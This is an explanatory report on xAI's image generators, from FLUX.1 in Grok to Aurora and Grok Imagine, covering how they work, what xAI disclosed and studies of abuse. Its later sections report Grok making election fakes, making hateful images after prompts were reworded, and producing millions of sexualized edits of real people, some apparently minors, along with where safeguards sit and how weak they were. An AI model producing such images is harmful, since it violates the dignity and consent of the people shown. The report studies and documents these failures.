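# xAI's image and video models: Aurora and the Hotshot acquisition

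## How Grok made images before Aurora

Elon Musk's company xAI announced the image-generation model Aurora on December 9, 2024 and built it into its chatbot, Grok. Before Aurora, Grok made images with FLUX.1, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs.

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers, and Grok appeared that November. For its first year, the chatbot was available only through X, the social network Musk had bought as Twitter in October 2022. X and xAI were separate companies under his control until March 28, 2025, when xAI acquired X in an all-stock deal. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026, so public shareholders now own part of the business too. xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The company was still called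 xAI when it released Aurora, bought Hotshot and launched Grok Imagine.

### How a model like FLUX draws a picture

FLUX.1 is a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its neural network has 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Black Forest Labs trained it with flow matching, a later and somewhat simpler form of the original diffusion method.

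Training needs a very large collection of images with captions. One program compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers. Working on this grid, which is called latent diffusion, takes far less computation than working on every pixel. Robin Rombach, the chief executive of Black Forest Labs, co-wrote the paper that introduced the method, according to *Out of the Black Forest*. Another program, the text encoder, turns the caption into numbers.

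The training software then spoils the image on purpose. Call the compressed image x, a grid of pure random noise n, and the share of noise t, which runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (nothing but noise). The spoiled version is

z = (1 − t)x + tn

The network receives z, t and the caption, and predicts n − x, the direction from the image to the noise. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction over a huge number of images and noise levels. Suppose one number in the grid is 0.8, the noise at the same spot is −0.4, and t is 0.5. The network receives 0.2, and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting t times that prediction from 0.2 recovers the original number, since 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

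To make a new picture, the software runs the same process backwards, with no original to recover. Metz (2024), in *This tiny startup is helping Musk’s Grok with image generation*, gives the example of a prompt for a photorealistic rabbit eating an ice cream sundae. The software encodes the prompt, fills a grid with noise and sets t to 1. The network predicts the direction from image to noise, and the software moves the grid a short step in the opposite direction. The network then makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner grid, and the steps repeat until t reaches 0, when a decoder expands the grid into pixels.

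The model works in small steps because jumping straight from pure noise to a finished image would produce a blur. Pure noise is compatible with many different pictures of a rabbit and a sundae, and a network trained to minimize squared error will predict something like their average. The first steps settle the rough layout, such as a pale shape on the left and a tall glass on the right. That rules out most of the other possible pictures, so the next prediction can be sharper, and details like fur and whipped cream come last. Developers can train a model to need very few steps, as Black Forest Labs did for the fastest version of FLUX.1.

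At every step, the network predicts a direction from both the noise and the prompt. Many diffusion models also strengthen the prompt's influence by computing one prediction with the prompt (v₁) and one without it (v₀), then following v₀ + s(v₁ − v₀), where s is greater than 1. With a larger s, the pictures match the prompt more closely and vary less.

What such a model can draw therefore depends heavily on the images and captions it was trained on. If a person's or cartoon character's name often appeared with their picture, typing the name will tend to produce their likeness.

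### FLUX comes to Grok

Grok began generating images on August 14, 2024, with the launch of Grok-2, a new version of its underlying language model. The Washington Times (2024) reported the launch that day and called image generation a first for the model. Notebookcheck's copy of xAI's post is dated August 13, so xAI seems to have published the announcement the evening before most of the press covered it. Some articles from December 2024 incorrectly date Grok's first image generator to October.

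xAI gave images one sentence in its *Grok-2 Beta Release*, a long post mostly about the language model's test scores. It wrote that it was "experimenting" with FLUX.1 in collaboration with Black Forest Labs, but did not give a price, an end date or the version of FLUX.1 that Grok would use. Subscribers to X's paid tiers, Premium and Premium+, could type a request to Grok and get a picture back. Musk promoted the feature with the line "Only $8/month", as reported in NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024).

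Black Forest Labs had launched only two weeks earlier, on August 1, 2024, from Freiburg. Its founding team included many of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, an earlier and widely used image generator. Metz reported $31 million in seed money from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. FLUX.1 came in three versions. The best, pro, was a paid product. Anyone could download dev for noncommercial use, and schnell (German for "fast") was free for any purpose.

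Users of the comparison site Artificial Analysis rated FLUX.1 above Midjourney 6.0 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 on some measures of quality, according to heise online's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*. FLUX.1 gave xAI, which previously had no image generator, one of the better ones available at the time, though people could also try the model outside Grok.

Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024) speculates that Musk may have liked Black Forest Labs because it appeared to have built in few of its competitors' restrictions. Musk's own explanation was that xAI was developing its own image system and users could keep experimenting with FLUX.1 until it was ready, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok can make images using Flux* (2024). TechPlugged's *Musk’s New Grok Upgrade Lets X Users Generate Unrestricted AI Images* adds that he regarded FLUX as a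 stopgap and estimated that xAI's system would take a few months. Aurora arrived just under four months later.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is a measure that stops a generator from making or showing a kind of image. A service like Grok can put safeguards in the training data, the chatbot, a filter on the finished image and its account rules. For example, a company might want to stop users from making fake crime pictures of real people, such as a photorealistic image of their town's mayor robbing a bank.

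Before the service existed, the company could have left photographs of the mayor out of the training data. The model would then not have learned his face, and the user would get a stranger in a ski mask. But the same model could not show the mayor opening a library either, and the company would have to train it further to reverse the decision. Excluding famous people and characters also takes a lot of sorting, because their pictures are all over the web. Black Forest Labs has not published FLUX's training data, but Axios found it hard to believe that it contained no copyrighted images, given how easily users generated Mickey Mouse and the Simpsons.

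The chatbot can also stop a request, because it reads the request before the image model does. It can decline to pass on the prompt about the mayor, or rewrite it to ask for an invented official. Grok declined some requests in August 2024, and Metz quotes it telling users that it had "a policy against generating or describing content that involves graphic violence or gore". Refusing at this point takes almost no computing, and a company can revise the chatbot's instructions in a day without touching the image model. However, the chatbot can judge a request only by its words.

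A filter on the finished image is usually a separate program trained to recognise certain content. In this case it would need to detect both the robbery and the mayor's face before withholding the picture. It can catch an unwanted picture that came from an innocent-sounding request. It will also make mistakes, perhaps blocking a scene from a school play, and it runs only after the company has paid to generate the image.

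Account rules set who may use the generator and what happens to people who misuse it. The company might let only paying customers make images, cap the number of pictures per day, or suspend anyone who breaks its terms. Someone might still make the picture of the mayor, but the company would know who had asked for it and could close the account.

At first, only subscribers could make images with Grok, presumably for commercial reasons. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualized images of real women and children, X restricted Grok's image tools to subscribers again. Fortune (2026) noted that users with credit card details on file are easier to identify, at least in theory. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app remained open to people who did not pay.

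A watermark or a note in a file's metadata can show viewers that a picture was machine-made, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one. On the day Grok-2 launched, The Washington Times could not determine whether its images had any such metadata.

### Renting a model and owning one

A company that replaces a licensed model with its own can choose the training data. When Grok used FLUX, Black Forest Labs had already chosen its training data, and xAI could at most have adjusted the model with further training. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told NPR that copyrighted images, or close copies of them, "could get X in trouble", even though another firm had built the generator.

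A company's costs also change when it builds its own model. According to *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe’s most valuable* (Lazarus, 2026), Black Forest Labs sells commercial licences to large companies and charges other customers for their use of models on its servers. Rombach put the split at roughly half and half. What xAI paid in 2024 would depend on which version it used, since schnell required no licence fee. A company with its own model spends heavily on researchers and training at the start, then pays mainly for the computers that run it. That suits a service with a very large audience. On December 6, 2024, three days before it announced Aurora, xAI opened Grok to people without a subscription, within usage limits. The two decisions may be unrelated, but a fee per image is harder to justify for users who bring in no subscription money.

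On the day Black Forest Labs launched, its investors made a case for staying with a supplier. Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) argued in *Investing in Black Forest Labs* that product teams should be able to build good tools on top of an image model without becoming experts in the research behind it. They had a financial interest in that argument, but it fairly describes what xAI got in August 2024, which was a strong image generator months before it had one of its own.

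Using FLUX gave xAI a head start but made it dependent on Black Forest Labs' release schedule, as image editing shows. In March 2025 xAI gave Grok a feature that let users edit an uploaded photo by describing the change they wanted. Black Forest Labs already sold tools for repainting part of an image, but it did not announce FLUX.1 Kontext, its model for editing from a written instruction, until the end of May. If Grok had still relied on FLUX, xAI would have had to wait, work with the older tools or find another supplier. Editing also makes checks on the request and the result more important, because an uploaded photo can contain a real person's face whatever the developer left out of the training data.

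Under the FLUX arrangement, several companies were responsible for the safeguards. Black Forest Labs controlled the training data, and its terms of service forbade users to pass off a generated image as a photograph of a real event. xAI ran the chatbot, and X, then a separate company, controlled the accounts. When the limits on Grok's images shifted within days of the launch, NPR could not tell whether X or Black Forest Labs was responsible, and neither company answered its questions. With Aurora, xAI controlled both the training data and the chatbot, and after its merger with X in March 2025 it also controlled the accounts. This makes it much easier to tell who is answerable for a given picture, but it does not make the limits stricter. The first impression reported in heise online's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok* was that Aurora had as few limits as the rest of the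 chatbot.

At the time of that switch, heise online described the status of the partnership with Black Forest Labs as unknown. According to an April 3, 2025 headline on Sifted's *Black Forest Labs* page, xAI was no longer working with the German company. Black Forest Labs later declined to work with xAI again.

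## What xAI disclosed about Aurora, and how it was released

Aurora reached the public on Saturday, December 7, 2024, two days before xAI announced it. The option "Grok 2 + Aurora (beta)" appeared in Grok's model menu, and people began posting Aurora's pictures on X. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new AI features, reported that everyone had the option on web and mobile, and that it disappeared later the same day. By Sunday afternoon the menu offered "Grok 2 + Flux (beta)" instead, according to Engadget's *Grok’s new ‘Aurora’ image generator is back, and rolling out to everyone* (2024).

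Musk replied to one user's Aurora pictures that weekend, calling the model "our internal image generation system" and saying it was "still in beta". He did not explain why it had disappeared. TestingCatalog mentions theories that the release was an accident or a deliberate test on live users. TechRadar's *Grok accidentally releases a new AI image maker for a little while* (2024) attributes the accident theory to Musk, but quotes him saying only that this was "just the beta version". Candid.Technology's *X pulls back Aurora AI image generator hours after launch* guesses that the model was unfinished and that users were making pictures that broke X's rules.

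xAI does not seem to have confirmed any of these. An accident is perhaps the likeliest, since a formal launch followed so soon. The rule-breaking pictures are a weaker explanation, because Aurora came back two days later with limits about as loose as before.

xAI formally launched Aurora on Monday, December 9, with *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), a post that does not mention the weekend. xAI made the model available on X "in select countries", without naming them, and promised it to all users within a week. By December 11 it was free to everyone, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s X Rolls Out ‘Photorealistic’ AI Image Generator to All Users*. Tom's Guide's *Grok Aurora image generator is live* noted that FLUX seemed to be completely gone from Grok.

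During the weekend, it was unclear whether Aurora was a new model. The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024) first raised the possibility that it was a modified FLUX, though an X employee, Chris Park, had called Aurora "brand new". xAI's announcement mostly settled this, because xAI described a different kind of network. FLUX is a diffusion model, and a little extra training could not have turned it into the model xAI described.

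### How Aurora draws a picture

xAI gave Aurora's design one sentence. It called the model an "autoregressive mixture-of-experts network" that had learned to predict the next token from interleaved text and images. An autoregressive model produces its output one piece at a time, each piece predicted from those before it. The pieces are tokens, which can be word fragments or patches of an image. Language models like the one behind Grok write text this way, and Aurora extends the method to pictures.

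The example below shows how such a model typically works. All of its numbers are illustrative, since xAI has published none of Aurora's.

A 512-by-512 image has 262,144 pixels, and treating each one as a token would give far too many tokens for this kind of network to handle comfortably. In Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, Ethan He, an engineer who worked on xAI's video models, makes the same point about a million-pixel image and says the usual remedy is to compress the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This turns a 512-by-512 image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, or 1,024 tokens.

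A separate program, the tokenizer, compresses the picture. In one common design, it has a codebook, a fixed list of perhaps 16,384 numbered entries, and replaces each patch with the number of the entry that fits best. Entry 5,210 might stand for smooth orange sky. Each number takes 14 bits to store, so the picture shrinks from 786,432 bytes to 1,792. Some tokenizers use short lists of continuous numbers instead of a codebook, and xAI has not disclosed which kind Aurora has.

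The network then treats the picture as a sequence, usually from left to right and top to bottom. It assigns the picture a probability by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens:

P(picture | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(x₁₀₂₄ | prompt, x₁, …, x₁₀₂₃)

Suppose the prompt is "a sailboat at sunset" and the network has finished the top 16 rows, which are all sky and sail. Token 513 is the first patch of row 17. The network gives every entry in the codebook a probability, and these might add up to 0.6 for entries that look like water, 0.3 for sand and 0.1 for the hull of a boat. The software draws one entry at random according to those probabilities. If it draws sand, the network uses that result to predict token 514, so the probability of sand might rise to 0.9 and the picture would then show a beach. After token 1,024, a decoder turns the grid back into pixels,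 adding plausible fine texture that the tokens were too coarse to record.

During training, the correct token is known because the picture is real. The software measures the error as −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The error is 1.20 when p is 0.3 and falls to 0.51 when p is 0.6. Training lowers the average error.

Generating an image one token at a time also avoids the blur that forces a diffusion model to work in small steps. The network never averages water and sand, because it has to generate one or the other before moving to the next token.

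"Mixture of experts" refers to the inside of the network. Many of its layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. With eight experts of equal size and two in use, a layer might compute

output = 0.7 × E₃(h) + 0.3 × E₆(h)

where h is the layer's input for that token, E₃ and E₆ are the chosen experts, and the weights come from the router. The expert blocks then do a quarter of the work they would do if all eight ran. The saving is in computation only, as the company still needs enough memory to hold all eight.

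### Why the design suits editing, and what it costs

"Interleaved" means text and images appear in the same sequence during training, much as a web page has a photograph between two paragraphs. A model trained like this can take a user's photograph as input without extra components. xAI illustrated this with a picture of a cat and the instruction "Make the cat anime style". In the 32-by-32 example, the tokenizer turns the cat photo into 1,024 tokens, and the instruction adds perhaps six more. The network then produces 1,024 new tokens and can refer to any part of the original photo when producing each one.

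The best prediction for a patch of wallpaper behind the cat is usually a copy of the same patch in the original photo, while the best prediction for the fur is a drawn version. But the network regenerates the wallpaper too, so parts of the photo that the user wanted to keep can change slightly. Diffusion models can also edit photographs, but their developers have to give the network a way to take in the original, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.1 Kontext.

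The main drawback of an autoregressive model is speed. A diffusion model might need 30 steps for our picture, each updating all 1,024 patches at once. An autoregressive model generates the patches one at a time, so it needs 1,024 steps. It may well do less arithmetic in total, because it handles each new token once and keeps the earlier results in memory. But at 10 milliseconds a step the picture takes about 10 seconds, against 3 seconds for 30 diffusion steps of 100 milliseconds each. Doubling the width and height gives 4,096 tokens and a wait of about 41 seconds. Using only a few experts per token reduces the computation in each step, which is probably part of that design's appeal here.

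A basic autoregressive model also can't change what it has already drawn. If it draws a hand with six fingers, it has to generate the rest of the image around that hand, whereas a diffusion model keeps adjusting the whole image until the end.

xAI was fairly early in putting this kind of generator in front of a mass audience. OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which reached developers in April 2025, is autoregressive too, and *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* lists the details of its architecture as undisclosed. Secrecy about the design was therefore not peculiar to xAI.

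### What xAI left out

The announcement does not give Aurora's size, number of experts or tokenizer type, and it includes no test scores. Its evidence of quality is a gallery of pictures that xAI chose, along with comparisons of several generators' pictures for the same prompt. One comparison shows Aurora's picture for "Cybertruck under an aurora" beside those from Google's Imagen 3, FLUX.1 Pro, Ideogram 2.0 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Readers can't tell how many attempts xAI made before choosing the pictures.

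xAI wrote only that it had trained Aurora on "billions of examples from the internet". An example could be a picture, a passage of text, or a page with both, though PetaPixel took the phrase to mean billions of pictures. xAI did not name any websites, or say whether it had used photographs posted on X, paid for any of the material, or filtered anything out. Data Phoenix's *Grok just got a new image generator and a free usage tier* said at the time that the company was "not keen on sharing the specifics".

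It is also unclear where the captions came from. He declined to discuss xAI's methods, but told Latent Space about his earlier work at the chipmaker Nvidia. He said that text found next to a video online often has nothing to do with what the video shows, and gave the example of mountain scenery titled "I'm so happy today". Developers therefore use another model to write detailed descriptions.

The post has no safety evaluation either. It doesn't report how often Aurora produced sexual images of real people in testing, or whether xAI tested for this. Developers normally put such results in a model card, a document describing a model's training, tests and known limits. xAI does not appear to have published one for Aurora.

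xAI's later documents don't fill the gap. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, 2025, describes procedures for managing malicious use and loss of control across the company's AI models, which are no substitute for test results on a particular image generator.

In July 2026 xAI published its first summary of training data under the European Union's AI Act, according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. The summary covers Grok 4.5, a language model. An update the following month, *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, mentions "licensed visual content" and "creator-sourced content", but again as training material for the language model. Companies can write such summaries for image generators too, as Microsoft did in *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026).

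A California law may still require xAI to disclose more about Aurora's training data. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers to post a summary, covering 12 categories of information, of the datasets used for any generative AI system released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Aurora was released within that period. xAI sued to block the law on December 29, 2025, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

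The argument makes some commercial sense, since a rival could learn from a detailed list of sources, but it is harder to apply to the high-level summary the law requires. The trial court refused to stop enforcement and xAI appealed, partly on free-speech grounds, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On*. CAIDP, a group that supports the law, expected the appeals court's opinion before the end of 2026 in its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

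### Photo editing and the developer API

The December announcement said that users would "soon" be able to edit their own pictures. They could already ask for changes to an image that Grok had just made, but they could not edit uploaded photographs until March 2025.

Developers got access the same month through xAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. xAI had promised on December 14, 2024 that this access would come "in the coming weeks". Some accounts date the launch to March 21, 2025, but Cyber Daily's *xAI adds new image generation capabilities in API* (2025) reported it on March 20. The model was called grok-2-image-1212, and "1212" probably refers to December 12, three days after Aurora's announcement. xAI charged $0.07 per image and allowed up to ten images per request.

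xAI's price of $0.07 an image was on the high side. Business Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI expands developer tools with groundbreaking image generation API* (2025) put FLUX at $0.05 an image, Imagen 3 at $0.03 and Ideogram at $0.08. Generating 10,000 images would have cost a developer $700 with xAI and $300 with Google's Imagen 3.

Developers also got fewer features than Grok's own users. According to Apidog's *Image Generations*, a copy of xAI's guide from April 2025, the API accepted only a text prompt. Developers could not submit a photograph for editing or set the image's size, quality or style.

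The guide also shows that a chat model rewrote every prompt before the image model received it. In its example, "A cat in a tree" becomes a long description that starts with a "3D render of a gray cat with green eyes" and adds a suburban backyard and a few clouds. The API returned the new wording along with the picture. Rewriting probably improved the results of short prompts, because the extra detail resembles the long captions that developers train on. But anyone who tested Aurora through the API was testing two models together. If a request for a real person produced a picture of a stranger, for example, the chat model might have removed the name.

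### Whether Grok Imagine still uses Aurora

xAI's current image model is not the one it announced in 2024, at least by name. A banner on the old Aurora announcement now reads "A newer model is available" and points to Grok Imagine, the image and video tool that xAI launched in July 2025. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, its guide for developers, was last updated on November 17, 2026 and lists grok-imagine-image-2.0 as the image model. It costs $0.04 an image and can edit using up to five reference pictures. The guide does not mention Aurora.

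The date of the change is much harder to establish. ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, ‘Spicy’ Mode* reported in August 2025 that Imagine had replaced Aurora, which it said xAI had retired in May after a run of offensive posts. But *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, still names Aurora as the generator paired with Grok in late December 2025. Part of the confusion may come from Musk, who, according to Tech.co's *Musk Shows Off X’s New AI Aurora Image Generator…with Memes*, suggested at the launch that the name would disappear and the model would become part of Grok. Users who no longer saw the name could not easily notice a replacement.

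Companies that resell access to xAI's models contradict each other about what generates Grok's images. Scenario's *Grok Imagine Image* says the model runs on Aurora, in wording very close to xAI's 2024 post. Atlas Cloud says Grok's image engine is a diffusion model based on FLUX. Neither cites evidence from xAI.

The interview with He gives some reason to think that Grok Imagine wasn't built on Aurora. He joined xAI in mid-2025, when it was about to build video models, and recalled that there was "no infra, no data, and no model". He also said that developers normally train an image model first and build the video model from it, and that such models usually use diffusion. If xAI did the same, Grok Imagine's pictures could come from a diffusion model unrelated to Aurora. But he may have meant only that xAI had no video model, and he was describing how the field works in general.

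xAI's own announcements leave the question open. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026), from January 28, covers speed, price and rankings, mostly for video. xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026) followed on August 7 and reports second place in the world for both image generation and editing on Arena, a site where users vote between competing outputs. Neither post describes the architecture or mentions Aurora. The new image model reached the developer documentation on August 13, according to the change log in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). xAI has therefore replaced Aurora as a product, but it has not disclosed whether the newer models were trained from scratch or developed from Aurora.

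## What tests and usage data show about images of real people

In August 2024, while Grok still used FLUX, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, gave Grok 60 prompts about the coming US presidential election. Grok rejected none of them, according to The Independent's *X’s AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*. It drew Kamala Harris taking drugs and Donald Trump looking ill in bed. CCDH also tried 20 prompts meant to produce hateful images. Grok accepted six as first written and the other 14 after rewording. It evidently had some safeguards by then, but they were easy to get past and don't seem to have covered the election.

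*Grok AI’s New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024), an article for the ratings company NewsGuard, compares Grok with Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 on 20 prompts based on false news stories. Grok produced 16 of the images, Midjourney nine and DALL-E 3 two. Brewster and Rubinson describe Grok as "at least 35 percent" more likely to comply, but the gap with Midjourney is 35 percentage points, and Grok produced nearly twice as many images as Midjourney.

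Only seven of those prompts were for a picture of a named politician. Grok produced images for four of them, and the other two generators produced none. Grok's refusals were also inconsistent. It produced an image of Joe Biden in hospice care but refused to show Xi Jinping having a stroke, on the grounds that it did not depict anyone's medical conditions.

Tests like these show what a generator will produce for someone who tries to misuse it, but not how often people do so. They also go out of date quickly. In the week of the launch, NPR got Grok to generate pictures of Harris and Trump holding firearms, but by Friday Grok was rejecting all requests for pictures of people with guns.

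The most thorough study of the period, Greene, Norton and Shapiro's *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (2025), tested OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI but not Grok. The researchers turned news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts and sent the full set to each company every week for 18 weeks, or 7,200 requests per company. OpenAI blocked 17%, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none, so Grok was not the only generator with few limits on politicians.

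The study still helps interpret the Grok tests. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, then began blocking about 64% of the prompts, with no clear change in its stated policy. A single day of testing would have missed this change. OpenAI's 17% figure is also misleading on its own, because OpenAI rewrote the prompts it accepted. Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still named a politician, so users could get an image that didn't show the person they had asked for.

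### Whether Aurora loosened the limits

Nobody seems to have repeated the August tests after Aurora replaced FLUX in December 2024, so the evidence on Aurora is mostly reporters' spot checks. PetaPixel asked for images of Biden ballet dancing with Vladimir Putin; Xi and Boris Johnson on a date at an amusement park; and Trump smoking a cigarette. Aurora drew all of them, along with Mickey Mouse dressed as a dictator. TechRadar reported that nudity was apparently the only thing Aurora would not show.

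A handful of accepted prompts show that Aurora would draw world leaders in silly or embarrassing scenes. FLUX had done that too, and PetaPixel described Aurora's rules as "similarly slack". These prompts aren't enough to calculate a refusal rate.

xAI's own launch material supports this reading. In one of its comparisons, Imagen 3 and DALL-E 3 refused to draw Musk, as The Decoder noted, and the other generators drew him. xAI picked the example, and its founder is an easy case, since he presumably didn't mind. But FLUX.1 Pro was among the generators that complied, and Data Phoenix judged it and Ideogram 2.0 to be as relaxed about real people as Aurora. The comparison therefore separates xAI from two strict competitors. It gives no reason to think that Aurora was looser than FLUX.

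Realism is more likely to have changed. CCDH had found that Grok, when it used FLUX, made convincing pictures of Trump but struggled with Harris, Tim Walz and JD Vance. Early Aurora users posted pictures of Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and The Decoder thought they looked remarkably close to photographs. xAI advertised "realistic portraits of humans" as a strength. Nobody measured the improvement, though, and PetaPixel still found problems with hands and a generally uncanny look.

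Grok also became free that week. If more fake pictures of real people circulated that December, the increase in users could explain it just as well as the improvement in how faces were rendered.

In January 2025 Signify, an organisation that tracks online hate for sports clubs, said reports of abuse had risen since Aurora's release, according to the Irish Examiner's *It is going to get much worse*. People had used the model to make photorealistic racist images of football players and managers, but the article gives no count of the images.

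### Counting the images of December 2025

Much better data exist for the end of 2025, because by then Grok was posting its pictures in public. Grok has its own account on X, @Grok, in addition to the chatbot inside X and the separate app and website. From the spring of 2025, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag the account and ask for a change. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where anyone who could view the thread could see it. On December 23 and 24, xAI made editing easier by adding an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X.

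Users then began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

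The Times and CCDH each estimated how many of the images were sexualized. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) had examined a slightly earlier sample for the research group AI Forensics.

| Study | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | 41% |
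| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear | 65% |

The shares probably differ mainly because the studies used different categories. The samples are so large that chance would move CCDH's 65% by less than a percentage point. Mislabeling is a bigger source of error, since all three studies relied on AI to sort the pictures. Bouchaud checked 100 by hand and found about the same proportions, but a check that small could miss an error of several percentage points.

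Applying the Times's share to all the images gives 1.8 million sexualized pictures of women. CCDH estimated about three million, based on a total of 4.6 million images over a slightly longer period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X, and a court dismissed the case. CCDH is hardly neutral, but the Times reached a similar order of magnitude with its own data.

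The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled them up:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

With so few cases, the estimate could range from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes these images as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's category was wider because it also included swimwear. Bouchaud manually reviewed the images of apparent minors and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

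These studies can't establish how many of the people were real or had agreed to be shown. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. In Bouchaud's sample of posts mentioning @Grok, 97.5% of the replies that tagged the account were to another user's post. That figure includes ordinary questions to the chatbot, so it doesn't measure consent, but it is consistent with the many complaints from women who found altered pictures of themselves.

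Only 6% of Bouchaud's images showed a public figure whom the labelling model recognised, and about a third of those figures were politicians. Testers in 2024 had mostly checked whether Grok would generate images of famous people. A year later, most of the people in its images were probably ordinary users or minor influencers, so a ban on famous names would have done little to protect them.

### Which model made them

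These pictures almost certainly came from Grok Imagine. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* attributes them to Aurora, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) says xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine in July 2025, including on the @Grok account. The commissioner had written submissions from both companies, so the commissioner's account is better evidence than the conflicting press reports.

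According to the same document, the new model was better at preserving a person's face when it edited a photograph. This helped with honest editing but also made this kind of abuse more harmful. The figures from that winter come from a later product with a public account and an editing button, so they are weak evidence about Aurora as xAI launched it in 2024.

### The restrictions of January 2026

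X and xAI told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on December 28 and began searching for offending pictures immediately. They took their main technical measures on January 8, when X limited image generation through @Grok to subscribers and xAI blocked the account from making sexualized pictures of identifiable people. xAI said it extended the block to the app and website on January 14. X also announced that nobody could use @Grok for images of "real people in revealing clothing".

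The measures had a clear effect on X. The share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X told the commissioner in March that Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half, but did not give the original number. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok now largely ignored requests for bikini images, though it still produced some milder versions.

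The app and website remained more permissive. AI Forensics found that they could produce full nudity and sexual acts, and the Times reported on January 22 that users could still make sexual content there in private. Much of that content may have shown invented adults, so it doesn't necessarily contradict xAI, whose block concerned identifiable people. But on January 19 AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people who appeared to be minors. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful fakes made in the app or on the website.

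Reuters tested the new limits with two rounds of spot checks. Grok complied less often in the second round, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the difference was chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were given the same or nearly identical requests and refused them all. Reuters did not ask for nudity or explicit acts, so its results cover milder images than the worst the app has produced.

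In June 2026, the International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that explicit fakes were still on Grok's platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, though the difference may matter little to the women shown in them.

### What regulators have decided

Canada's privacy commissioner published the fullest findings so far on June 11, 2026, and concluded that X and xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law in two ways. They had used people's personal information to make sexualized fakes without valid consent, and no reasonable person would consider that use appropriate. The commissioner reasoned that a fake picture is personal information because it appears to be about an identifiable person.

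X and xAI replied that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that users made the pictures for personal and artistic purposes. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business. The commissioner also found that they had prepared poorly. X's privacy assessment covered only Aurora until March 2026, eight months after Grok Imagine had replaced it. In its own assessment, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualized fakes as a "low" risk.

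The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies showed that their safeguards worked. The companies declined, but agreed to the other recommendations, including a yearly independent audit, and promised quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner accepted that the safeguards had improved, but said the companies had not shown that they were effective, and left the matter unresolved. The American Bazaar (2026) pointed out that the office can't impose fines or compel changes.

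Britain and the European Union have stronger powers, but neither has reached a decision. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case against X on January 12, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open after an update on October 14. Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, and in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert.

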